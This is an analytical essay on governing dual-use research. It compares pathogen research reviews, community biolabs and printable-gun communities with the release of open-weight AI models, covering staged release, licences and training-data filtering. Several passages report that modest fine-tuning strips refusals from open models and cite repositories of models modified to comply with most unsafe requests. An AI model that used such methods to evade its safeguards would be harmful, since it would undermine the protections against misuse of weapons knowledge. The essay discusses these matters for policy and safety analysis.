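The reviewers received only four proposals in seven years, which is suspiciously few and surprised the people who had helped write the policy. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of them may work at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the definition. If they understood it, most of the research the policy was written for never reached the reviewers.

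The grant for bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows how a project can miss a review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the work and decided that it fell outside both the pause and the later procedure. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to that reading, because the wording left so much to judgment. This discretion also meant that the agency paying for a project decided whether stricter reviewers would see it. Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute responsible for the grant, later shouted at each other in a Senate hearing over whether the work was "gain-of-function" research. Paul meant any work that makes a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that requires the special review.

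As a condition of the grant, NIH required the researchers to stop and report if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that the organisation holding the grant had failed to report a relevant finding promptly, which the organisation disputed. NIH also says that the viruses in the project were too genetically different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have produced it. The condition was sensible, but it relied on the researchers to report results that would halt their own work.

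Some researchers object to early review in principle because nobody can know a new pathogen's properties before making it. Epstein replies that without early review, researchers would have to finish an experiment to find out whether they should have started it. Reviewers can only work with what experts reasonably expect, so they will sometimes be wrong.

Outsiders have little chance to check whether the reviewers judge risks correctly. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the health agencies assess the risks of research before deciding whether to fund it, but publish little about these reviews. In 2023, GAO had asked the department to say more about who the reviewers are and how they apply the criteria, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

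### The US rules in late 2026

In May 2024 the White House merged the separate policies into a single, broader one. The new version dropped the condition that a pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein finds this hard to explain, because it lets researchers argue that basic knowledge alone is worth the risk of causing a pandemic.

The merged policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter oversight, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts thought it was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk research. NIH suspended projects in June. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 puts the number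 at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The order allowed 120 days for a replacement policy, but the United States Government (2026) issued it after more than fourteen months, on 20 July 2026. The policy bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or reviving an extinct one. If a proposal might fall under the ban, a single government-wide panel has to review it before any agency can fund it. The panel should normally finish within 90 days.

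Two parts of the policy address weaknesses of the old system. The panel serves all agencies, so an agency that wants to fund a project no longer supplies the final reviewers. Each year, the panel may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that their work falls outside the rules. A researcher who notices during a project that it may meet the banned definition must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. If the researcher doesn't, the laboratory can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

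The definitions remain a problem. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch thinks agencies could apply the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that stopping whole categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

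The policy still does not ban privately funded research, although institutions that receive federal money must report any such work they do with other funds. For manuscripts, it only suggests that journals consider stricter review. It also exempts purely computational research, including models that design new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. A team could therefore train such a model with a federal grant and publish the weights without this policy requiring a review first.

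Much of the system did not yet exist in mid-November. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), suspended projects stay on hold until the panel exists and the agencies issue guidance. The panel was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still told researchers to wait for the guidance.

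### How much depends on timing

These cases suggest that reviewers can change research mainly at the proposal stage, before there is a manuscript. A researcher can easily switch to a safer method before an experiment begins. By the time it is finished, the researcher has spent years on it, colleagues know the result, and reviewers can do little except make the paper less useful.

The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of reviewers also had different powers. The panels that reviewed proposals could withhold money, while the biosecurity board in 2011 had nothing to withhold. A board with legal power over publication might have kept Fouchier's methods out of print, at least for a while. Early review would have done nothing about horsepox if the reviewers could only offer Tonix their opinion. Early review seems to work when the reviewers control something the researcher needs, and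 there is no good evidence here that it works without that.

Late review of the bird flu papers delayed them by months, led to clearer versions and embarrassed the government into writing rules for the next case. These gains would matter less for model weights. A delay of a few months helps defenders only if someone uses the time to prepare them, and rules for the next model don't affect one that is already online.

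### Who reviews open-weight models now

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of openly licensed models from some of the paperwork it requires of others. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to misuse it, and reduce any risks it finds. It must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

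Under these rules, the developer assesses its own model and can publish the weights without the Commission's approval. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers that break the rules and demand that they recall a model. A recall is unlikely to work for an open model, though it could work for a closed one.

A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Signatories promise to send the Commission a report on their model's risks and, in most cases, to have independent evaluators test the model. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, so it encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand and on warning the people who will build on the model. They also urge the Commission's evaluators to prevent a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while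 equally capable open ones receive hardly any.

The United States reportedly already has such a two-tier system. Hess (2026) reported in August, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, that the Trump administration's new voluntary guidelines for overseeing frontier models exempt American companies' open-weight models. The White House had no plans to publish the guidelines. If the report is accurate, the government wants to review the models a company could still withdraw, but not those it couldn't.

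The reported exemption for open models has some justification at the moment, because American open models trail the best Chinese ones and releasing another may well add little risk. But that is a reason to exempt weak models, and this exemption would still cover an American open model that caught up with the best closed ones.

Several developers also invite outside assessors to test a model before release. AISI and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, have tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic this way. The company decides how long the assessors get and what they can see, and it can release the model whatever they find. Company control also limited Z.ai's two-week test of GLM-5.3, for which Z.ai picked the security firms.

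OpenAI's first open-weight language model since 2019 had a little more outside scrutiny. In July 2025 the company postponed the release, citing safety. Özcan and colleagues welcomed this as a possible precedent but pointed out that OpenAI was applying its own framework voluntarily, without external oversight. The company had outside experts comment on its testing methods before it published the weights that August. Like the biosecurity board in 2011, they could advise but had no power to stop publication.

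When one developer considers a model too risky to publish, another can also release a comparable one with few checks, much as a paper that *Science* turned down came out in *PLOS ONE*. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues observe that DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks, was meanwhile free for anyone to download, though they concede that those benchmarks don't measure the specific danger Anthropic was worried about.

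Government institutes can test an open model without anyone's permission once it is online, as AISI and CAISI did with GLM-5.2. They can examine it more thoroughly than a closed model because they have the weights. Their results can help defenders and inform decisions about the next model, but come too late to affect the tested model's release.

| Arrangement | Before or during training | Before release | After release |
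|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for open models with systemic risk | Developer notifies the Commission | Developer tests the model and reduces risks, but needs no approval | Developer reports serious incidents; the Commission can investigate and fine |
| US voluntary review | Framework not public | Reportedly exempts American open-weight models | Framework not public |
| Assessors invited by the developer | Rarely involved | Test the model, but cannot block it | Depends on their agreement with the developer |
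| Government institutes using downloaded weights | No role | No role unless the developer invites them | Test freely |

The EU's notice to the Commission is the only formal step in the table that can come before training ends, and it does not let the Commission veto the project. A review with the force of the US grant panels would require leverage over the developer. Companies pay for most large training runs themselves, so these runs are closer to the privately funded horsepox work than to the government-funded bird flu work. Governments do provide research grants and time on public supercomputers, and they could make outside review a condition of both. That would cover universities and smaller developers, but few of the companies with the most capable models.

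Reviewers would find the results of a training run harder to predict than those of a flu experiment. They could still ask at the start whether the developer intends to publish the weights and what data it plans to use, since it is too late to filter the data once the model has learned from it. They could also agree on test results that would pause training until they had reviewed it again. After the Wuhan grant, it would be unwise to let the developer run those tests alone.

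A review just before release may also be more useful for weights than it was for the bird flu papers. The biosecurity board could find nobody to distribute the full text to selected readers. A company whose reviewers advise against publishing the weights can keep the model on its own servers and let customers use it there. The company gives up much less by accepting that advice than Fouchier would have, and most users can still use the model. But those who need to run it on their own machines can't, and the company may still reject the advice if a competitor is about to publish.

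## Relying on the norms of a community

When outsiders can only advise, restraint depends on the developer and the people who use its models. Community biolabs have tried similar self-restraint for well over a decade. Most US biolabs are funded by membership fees, donations and paid classes, so rules attached to federal research money rarely apply to them. In the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Hackers of doom* (2018), William So of the FBI said there was no real national governance for people without government funding. The FBI relied instead on biohackers, as many amateur biologists call themselves, to report suspicious behaviour.

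### How the biolabs wrote their own rules

In April 2009 iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering, stopped admitting amateur teams, citing liability and the lack of any safety framework for work outside institutions. According to *About DIYbio.org*, the amateurs responded by organising a safety working group.

Two years later DIYbio.org, the movement's main network, held two congresses to draft codes of ethics. Delegates from five European countries met in London in May 2011, and members of six North American groups met in San Francisco in July. Both drafts call for openness, public education, wider access to biotechnology and peaceful use. Both address safety with the same three words, "Adopt safe practices." The Europeans added modesty and accountability, and the North Americans added a line praising tinkering. Nobody has formally revised either draft since, according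 to DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics*.

A member can't judge from three words whether a particular experiment is safe, and neither draft sets a penalty, so the labs approved projects one at a time. At Genspace, the directors assess each new member and project, according to *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013). In December 2011 Genspace also recruited an outside board of academic, government and industry professionals. According to The Scientist's *DIYbio low risk high potential*, the board answers safety questions, reviews some projects and checks that the lab follows the federal guidelines on genetic engineering, although those guidelines bind only institutions with federal funding.

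BioCurious, a biolab in Silicon Valley, requires a safety orientation for everyone who does wet-lab work, whatever their degrees. A safety committee can approve, change or reject members' experiments with organisms not on an approved list, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. One group there had built a printer that sprayed living cells onto a surface and wanted to print mammalian tissue. BioCurious refused because it would have treated the work as biosafety level 2, for which it lacked the facilities, according to a message in the mailing-list thread *Ask a Biosafety Expert* (2013).

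Most community biolabs stop at biosafety level 1, the lowest of four, which covers organisms that don't normally make healthy people ill. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) reports at least one exception, a lab in Berkeley that allows level 2. Another lab, BioCurious, forbids members to inject anything into people or to take genetically modified material out of the lab.

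People who worked at home had no committee to ask. In January 2013 DIYbio.org opened a free service for them, *Ask a Biosafety Expert*. Anyone could submit a question, and professional biosafety officers would discuss it and publish an answer. In March 2014 a beginner asked how to experiment harmlessly, and the officers advised using only the lowest-risk organisms. The panel grew from three volunteers to 14, and Jason Bobe (2014), a co-founder of DIYbio.org, told the mailing list that it had answered six questions in a few weeks.

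The service later closed. Mehlman and colleagues blame the cost of liability insurance. Another difficulty, according to the closure notice, was that the advisers often knew little about the questioner's workspace. A safety officer at Genspace could inspect the bench in person.

Later efforts went into training and manuals. Professional biosafety officers taught a three-day course for biolabs in Baltimore in 2019, and a year later community members published a 260-page safety handbook. The handbook offers much more than the 2011 codes, but Mehlman and colleagues found no specific safety recommendations in it for CRISPR, the cheap gene-editing method that had made amateur work more powerful. It also leaves open whether a member who learns of a dangerous experiment elsewhere should report it.

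### The FBI moves from raids to outreach

In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York, called the emergency services because his wife had stopped breathing. The responders noticed laboratory equipment, and FBI agents in protective suits searched the house. Kurtz had some harmless soil bacteria and a machine for copying DNA, as Zimmer (2009) recounts in *The Worry of Biohacking*. Prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained bacteria for his art, but never with bioterrorism, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

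The FBI then changed its approach. It put an agent, Edward You, in charge of outreach to synthetic biologists, began sending people to amateur meetings in 2009 and sponsored iGEM. Agents from its 56 field offices introduced themselves to leading biohackers, according to Charisius, Friebe and Karberg (2013) in *Becoming biohackers*. In June 2012 the FBI paid for almost sixty people from several continents to attend a three-day conference near San Francisco.

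The US biosecurity board, which soon had to deal with the bird flu papers, had made the case for this approach in *Strategies to Educate Amateur Biologists and Scientists in Non-life Science Disciplines* (2011). It interviewed eight experts, among them Bobe and You, and concluded that organised amateurs cared about their reputation and wanted safety advice. It therefore recommended attaching warnings about misuse to that advice. Grushkin and colleagues add that personal contact helps both sides, since lab members know whom to call and agents learn to recognise a false alarm. The 2012 conference also included coaching on handling television interviews.

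The board's interviewees said that many amateurs considered their own work harmless and thought the government should worry about states and terrorist groups with substantial budgets. Others distrusted the police. When Bobe offered biolabs a free poster and magnet advertising the advice service, Marc Juul (2014), writing from the address of a Danish hackerspace, objected that the service wasn't anonymous and could expose people to a visit from the authorities. If enough people shared that fear, those with the most worrying questions would have been the least likely to use the service.

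The anthropologist Scroggins attended the 2012 conference and thought the FBI was recruiting biolabs into a surveillance network (*This Is a New Thing in the World*, 2017). Agents told the audience that they belonged to a "new FBI" and presented scenarios that he found far-fetched. In one, an amateur comes back from Asia and starts asking colleagues for papers on the poison ricin. People chuckled, and someone suggested confronting her in a friendly way. Most of the European and Asian guests skipped that day's session to visit San Francisco, which may have been an objection to the FBI or just a wish to see the city.

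European biolabs also had less need for an informal understanding with the police, because many already answered to licensing authorities. A Dutch group told the conference that it had to keep a safety manual of at least 400 pages and name an officer who was personally responsible for safety. Edward You told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that foreign scientists wanted similar partnerships, but that police forces elsewhere had no equivalent of the FBI's local coordinators for weapons of mass destruction.

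It is hard to judge whether the outreach made anyone safer. It clearly reduced the risk of another Kurtz case, which was valuable in itself. But an observer quoted by Motherboard pointed out that the relationship had not yet faced a "triggering event", such as an outbreak that people suspect biologists caused.

### What researchers found in the labs

The best numbers come from an online survey that Grushkin and colleagues ran for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, between January and March 2013. They recruited respondents through the DIYbio.org message board, lab forums and community leaders. They estimated that the 359 respondents made up about a tenth of the movement. Of the respondents, 82% lived in the United States.

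Only 8% of those who answered the question worked exclusively at home. Twelve of 210 (about 6%) had worked with level 2 organisms in the previous two years, mostly human cell lines. About 45% had added a gene to bacteria, but 13% had synthesised a gene. Three quarters opposed additional government oversight at the time, and 57% also opposed it for the future.

The survey is good evidence that the organised part of the movement was neither secretive nor very advanced. But someone hiding an experiment was unlikely to see the invitation or answer it, so the survey is a poor guide to anyone outside that group. The researchers were also close to their subject, since Grushkin co-founded Genspace and Bobe helped with the questions.

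Scroggins spent 24 months at BioCurious, first as a volunteer and then as a member, and saw how the rules worked day to day. He recounts a dispute over people drinking from laboratory containers. Before the FBI's guests toured the lab in 2012, a board member told him that nobody had cleaned it and that it had run out of biological waste bags. None of this was dangerous with the organisms in use, but it would have been at a higher biosafety level.

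He also shows how little the members could do. One group tried to make bacteria glow with a commercial kit. They misread the instructions, skipped the comparison sample and kept no notebook. The plates stayed dark. Four days later, a member emailed that a leftover flask of broth was glowing on a shelf, and the group took his word for it.

In *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories* (2021), Sundaram argues that people who want to regulate amateur biology tend to overlook how much the labs already regulate themselves. Her article, a policy analysis that does not count accidents, questions whether unregulated work is necessarily unsafe and whether official oversight necessarily makes work safer. The second doubt is fair, because the US laboratories that mishandled anthrax and smallpox in 2014 were under far stricter rules than any community biolab.

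### What the lack of attacks can show

Mehlman and colleagues found no reports of dangerous lapses in community labs by 2023, and no attack by a member of such a lab has come to light since. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, published in August 2026, still lists amateur biology among weakly governed areas of research, but the problem it describes is inconsistent standards.

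This record shows that predictions of an early disaster were wrong. In 2012, for instance, *The Atlantic* published a scenario, set a few years ahead, in which anonymous biohackers design a virus to kill the US president. The record also suggests that opening shared labs to the public did not attract many people who wanted to do harm.

The clean record of community biolabs does not prove that their norms prevented attacks. Most members could not have built a dangerous pathogen if they had tried, so the norms rarely had to stop anyone capable of it. A group without that ability would have had the same record with no code of ethics.

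Ten years is also a short time for judging how often rare events happen. Even if any attack would have been noticed, ten years without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an underlying rate as high as three per decade. That calculation assumes that members' abilities stay the same, but *DIY biology a risk in the making* argues that the skills gap isn't fixed, because biolabs bring novices together with trained biologists.

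Smaller accidents could easily go unnoticed. Federal laboratories must report certain accidents, which is partly why so many of theirs are known, but biolabs have no general duty to do so. Whole laboratories can also escape attention. An unlicensed one in Reedley, California, was discovered in December 2022 when a city inspector noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Officials found containers inside labelled with the names of infectious agents. The laboratory belonged to a company selling medical tests and had no connection to DIYbio, and neither the FBI's outreach nor the biolabs' norms influenced it.

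### People outside the norms

In 2017 Josiah Zayner, a biohacker with a doctorate in biophysics, injected himself with CRISPR material on a livestream, hoping to grow muscle. It didn't work. In 2018 another biohacker injected himself with a homemade herpes treatment, also on a livestream. BioCurious would have forbidden both injections, but neither man needed its permission. Zayner told *The Atlantic* in 2018 that he regretted his stunt after seeing others go further.

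Zayner's company, The Odin, sells genetic engineering kits to the public. A writer for the *New Yorker* with almost no background in genetics paid $209 for one and made bacteria resistant to an antibiotic in a weekend. Such bacteria are already common, so she added no real danger, but no committee had reviewed her plan. Selling kits doesn't breach the 2011 codes, both of which call for wider access to biotechnology.

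The community's strongest penalty is exclusion from labs and meetings, which matters little to someone who works in a garage and has an online audience. Mehlman and colleagues point out that comparable hobbies, such as drone flying, amateur rocketry and ham radio, combine self-regulation with some law. The law on self-experiments has had little effect so far. The US Food and Drug Administration declared in 2017 that selling kits for do-it-yourself gene therapy without approval was illegal, but by 2023 it had not acted against any individual. California began requiring a warning label on such kits, but *MIT Technology Review* found that no product on sale met the law's definition.

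Scientific American concedes in *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* that norms hardly affect people intent on harm, but adds that such people could just as easily work in a government or university laboratory. The anthrax letters of 2001 support this because the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them, though some experts dispute the evidence.

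Germany relies less on goodwill and bans genetic engineering outside licensed laboratories, so an amateur who repeated the *New Yorker* writer's experiment at home would commit an offence. Interviews for *Make your own laboratory* found German amateurs largely content with the rules and able to do plenty without modifying genes, although American commentators often warn that strict rules would drive amateurs underground. *Envisioning grassroots science* describes German biolabs as small and often temporary, with projects in areas such as environmental monitoring and sustainable materials.

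People who had gone underground might have declined an interview, so these studies don't refute the warning. Neither country has had a known attack from a biolab, so the record can't show that the German rule is safer. It does suggest that an amateur movement can survive a clear legal limit.

### Gun designers have norms too

Communities that design printable guns also have codes of conduct, reputations and experienced members who help beginners. Deterrence Dispensed, the group behind the FGC-9 carbine, used online chat rooms where volunteers built each other's designs and reported faults before release. Designers gained respect by publishing working, well-documented files. The group's concern for safety was mainly for the person firing the gun.

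Printable-gun designers shared a norm of spreading the files. When a website deleted their designs, they took this as a reason to copy them more widely, as Defense Distributed had done after Thingiverse removed gun designs in 2012. A member who proposed withholding a design because criminals might use it would have been opposing the group's purpose.

Some amateur biologists might have taken their field the same way. In 2010 the programmer Meredith Patterson presented a "Biopunk Manifesto", modelled on an earlier manifesto by encryption activists. According to *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, she asked biopunks to take responsibility for their research but rejected the precautionary principle as a paternalistic attempt to silence researchers. Biolabs mostly followed the habits of professional science instead. *DIY Bio* (Ikemoto, 2017) criticises the movement for adopting the values of universities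 and companies without developing a robust ethics of its own. Following professional habits probably helped safety, though, because many members had learned laboratory discipline at work and brought it with them.

### When norms work

The biolabs' norms seem to have worked because they ruled out little that members wanted to do. Someone who came to learn genetics or make art with bacteria lost almost nothing by avoiding pathogens. To follow similar norms, gun designers would have had to give up the activity that brought them together. A community's norms can strengthen an aim that its members already have, but these cases offer little evidence that they can reverse one.

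Working in the same room also mattered, because directors could approve chemicals, watch an experiment and lock the door, none of which the online advice service could do.

Labs and their members also had something to lose. A biolab depends on a lease, insurance and the patience of local officials, and it could lose all three after one serious accident. Many members had careers in science to protect. Zayner had less reason to worry because controversy brought attention to his business.

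Finally, the people asking for restraint offered useful help. When a biosafety officer helps a lab member with an experiment, the officer can mention its risks, and the member has a reason to come back. Offering help works just as well for gun designers, whose advice to beginners makes the files spread faster.

### Companies that publish weights

Companies that release open weights have addresses, investors and customers, so they have plenty to lose. But their aims make community norms less likely to restrain them. Many developers regard openness as a good in itself, for reasons that range from scientific progress to independence from a few American companies. In this they resemble the designers of printable guns more than the members of the community biolab Genspace, although their models have far more legitimate uses than the guns do.

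A community norm can persuade one developer to withhold a model without stopping another from publishing it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it for disinformation. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built a copy and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI staff and others he changed his mind, mainly because he didn't want to weaken a norm that might matter for later models. In August two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own copy. OpenAI released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

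Companies have since made more formal promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. The frameworks were to set limits beyond which risks would be intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Four more companies signed later. By the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Meta but not Z.ai. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai staff helped to write, came more than a year after the deadline.

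DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign in Seoul, although DeepSeek joined a similar set of Chinese commitments that December. Like the biolabs' promises, these commitments apply only to those who join.

Signing doesn't guarantee compliance either. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The average score was about 52%. The average for protecting unreleased weights against theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so some may have done better than their scores suggest. But outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if they can't see whether it is keeping it. The biolabs solved this problem by having people work in a shared room.

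### Users who accept a licence

Developers can also try to set norms for users by publishing weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, as Meta did with Llama and BigScience with BLOOM. McDuff and colleagues (2024) counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories that had adopted such a licence by the end of 2023.

Adoption of a licence is much easier to measure than compliance with it. Jewitt and colleagues, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), traced licences from 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model passed into an application, the new project dropped the restrictive terms by using a more permissive licence. Much of this is probably carelessness, but the next user may never learn that the original developer prohibited anything.

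Other users remove restrictions on purpose. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) identified more than 8,000 repositories of open models that people had modified to refuse less. The 20 modified models tested complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified ones. The people who share such models have their own norm, which is that a model should do what its user asks. They also help each other, test each other's versions and rank the results, much as the gun designers do.

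A developer can do little when it discovers a breach of its terms for using openly released weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised, but it had no account to close and no realistic prospect of suing. Within days it changed its policy to let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

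A licence has more effect on established companies than on criminals, because those companies have lawyers, customers and assets that a court could reach. A bank will probably keep to the terms, because a breach could cost it more than the model is worth. Criminals have already accepted much greater legal risks than breaching a licence. A developer can reasonably use a licence to discourage careless or embarrassing uses by established businesses, but should not lower its estimate of deliberate misuse because the licence forbids it.

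## Leaving dangerous parts out and limiting who gets access

A developer that doesn't expect a licence to stop criminals can try to limit who gets the file, or publish it without the parts criminals would want. Restricting access tends to fail because one recipient passes the file on. If the developer removes parts, someone may put them back, or the rest may be dangerous enough without them.

### Screening customers for gun files

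In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped offering gun files to residents of the state. At the time, anyone could download them from the company's website. The company took the files down by the end of the month, and from August to November it sold them by post on USB drives and SD cards. In 2020 it put them back online, with checks on who was requesting them. According to Krause, who took these facts from the company's own complaint, it now sends the files by encrypted transfer and excludes everyone outside the United States, as well as people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence.

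These exclusions seem designed to keep the company within New Jersey's law and federal export rules, and they have little to do with what a customer intends. On these criteria alone, a man in Ohio who was planning a robbery would get the files, while a law-abiding collector in Newark would be turned away for lacking a licence.

By 2018, copies of the Liberator files had been on The Pirate Bay for five years, so screening changed only who got them from Defense Distributed. It probably put off some casual visitors, and mail orders gave the company its customers' addresses. Anyone the company turned away could find the same files elsewhere in a few minutes. Screening mainly benefited the company, which could show a court that it had tried to obey the law.

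Screening can do more for a new design that nobody has copied yet, but it quickly becomes less effective as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. The risk would be higher with gun designers, because many of them see spreading files as their main goal.

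The biosecurity board's plan to share the full bird flu papers with selected researchers failed before the papers could leak, because nobody would take charge of the list of recipients.

### Approving people before they download weights

Meta tried managed access with its first Llama model in February 2023. Researchers applied, and those Meta approved could download the weights. About a week after the announcement, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to a full copy. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but this had little lasting effect, as with the State Department's attempt to remove the Liberator gun files. That July, Meta offered Llama 2 to nearly anyone who accepted the licence.

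The approval process delayed general access by about a week. It also left researchers who applied honestly and waited for an answer worse off than people who took the leaked copy.

Managed access is more secure when approved people use the model on the company's own servers, as with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They have no file to leak, and the company can close an account that someone misuses. Someone could still steal the weights from the company, or a customer could share a login, but the company might notice either. This arrangement doesn't help people who need the weights themselves.

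### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first well-known staged release of a language model. The company had trained it in four sizes. It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters (weights), in February 2019. It then released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

OpenAI used the months between releases to look for misuse and work with outside researchers, including a group at Cornell University that asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. According to OpenAI's announcement that November, the 355-million version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Releasing the full model therefore added very little to what people could already download, and OpenAI could show this beforehand, with more direct evidence of marginal risk than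 most developers have had.

The delay itself achieved less, since a full-size copy was already public by August and the misuse OpenAI feared did not obviously appear. The caution looks excessive in hindsight, but nobody could have known that in February, and delaying a text generator by nine months did the public little harm.

Releasing smaller versions of a model first works only if they are a good guide to the larger ones. That was roughly true of GPT-2, whose larger versions mostly wrote more fluently. This assumption is riskier for current models, since a larger one may complete a cyberattack that a smaller one can't begin. Moonshot and Z.ai avoided this problem by giving early users access to the finished models they planned to publish.

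A hosted period is just an early launch unless the company would really hold the weights back if testing went badly. A developer should therefore say before the first stage what result would delay the weights, and leave testers enough time to find it.

### How data filtering works

Developers who expect the weights to reach everyone can instead try to make them less dangerous. Understanding how a language model learns helps show where they can intervene.

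1. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous collection of text and learns to predict what comes next. It picks up most of its factual knowledge here.
2. In mid-training, a shorter stage also called annealing, the developer uses a smaller and better selection, often with more science, code or instructions.
3. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The model also learns to refuse harmful requests at this stage.

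Data filtering can remove documents from the first two stages of training and practice tasks from the third. Filtering early is more thorough, but the developer has to commit to it before spending most of the money. If the filter turns out to be too weak or too strict, the developer has to retrain the model to correct the problem properly.

Refusal training doesn't remove the knowledge it keeps a model from sharing. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain et al., 2023) describes fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. Researchers have repeatedly found that a modest amount of further training can undo refusals in open models.

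A gap in a model's knowledge should be harder to reverse than a trained refusal, because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. Someone has to obtain the missing data, check that it is good, and train the model until it learns the material.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several models from scratch and varying how much text about biological threats the training data contained. The team came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), including 50 billion in the final stage, called annealing.

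The filter had two steps. A simple program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and were kept. A small language model then classified the rest as either about the dangerous subject or ordinary biology. This classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

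The researchers also tried a cruder version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. With the classifier, the share of annealing documents removed fell to 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of those the blocklist caught. This gives some idea of how much harmless science a keyword search discards.

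The team tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons. The questions themselves are meant to be harmless. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version that never showed the model the options side by side.

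On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they roughly matched the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the filtered-out subject. By the team's comparison, this was more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand.

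When the researchers trained the models further on harmless encyclopedia text, the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge, while the defence they used for comparison quickly wore off. This result may matter more in everyday use, because people routinely fine-tune open models for innocent reasons and publish the results. A safeguard that disappears when a company adapts a model to its own documents will fail without anyone attacking it.

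#### Where the filter failed

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and supplied each with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring when the person wouldn't understand the information and the model can explain it.

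They had more success against this problem with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts the model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Combining it with filtering worked better than either alone, but no combination withstood every attack they tried. They also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, but this gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised scores on questions the models were supposed to fail.

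Filtering also seems to work much better against some dangers than others. Facts about a pathogen appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never sees them can't state them precisely. But a model needs no specialist knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why earlier experiments with filtering toxic text had mixed results. A developer worried about fraud or harassment should therefore expect little from removing documents.

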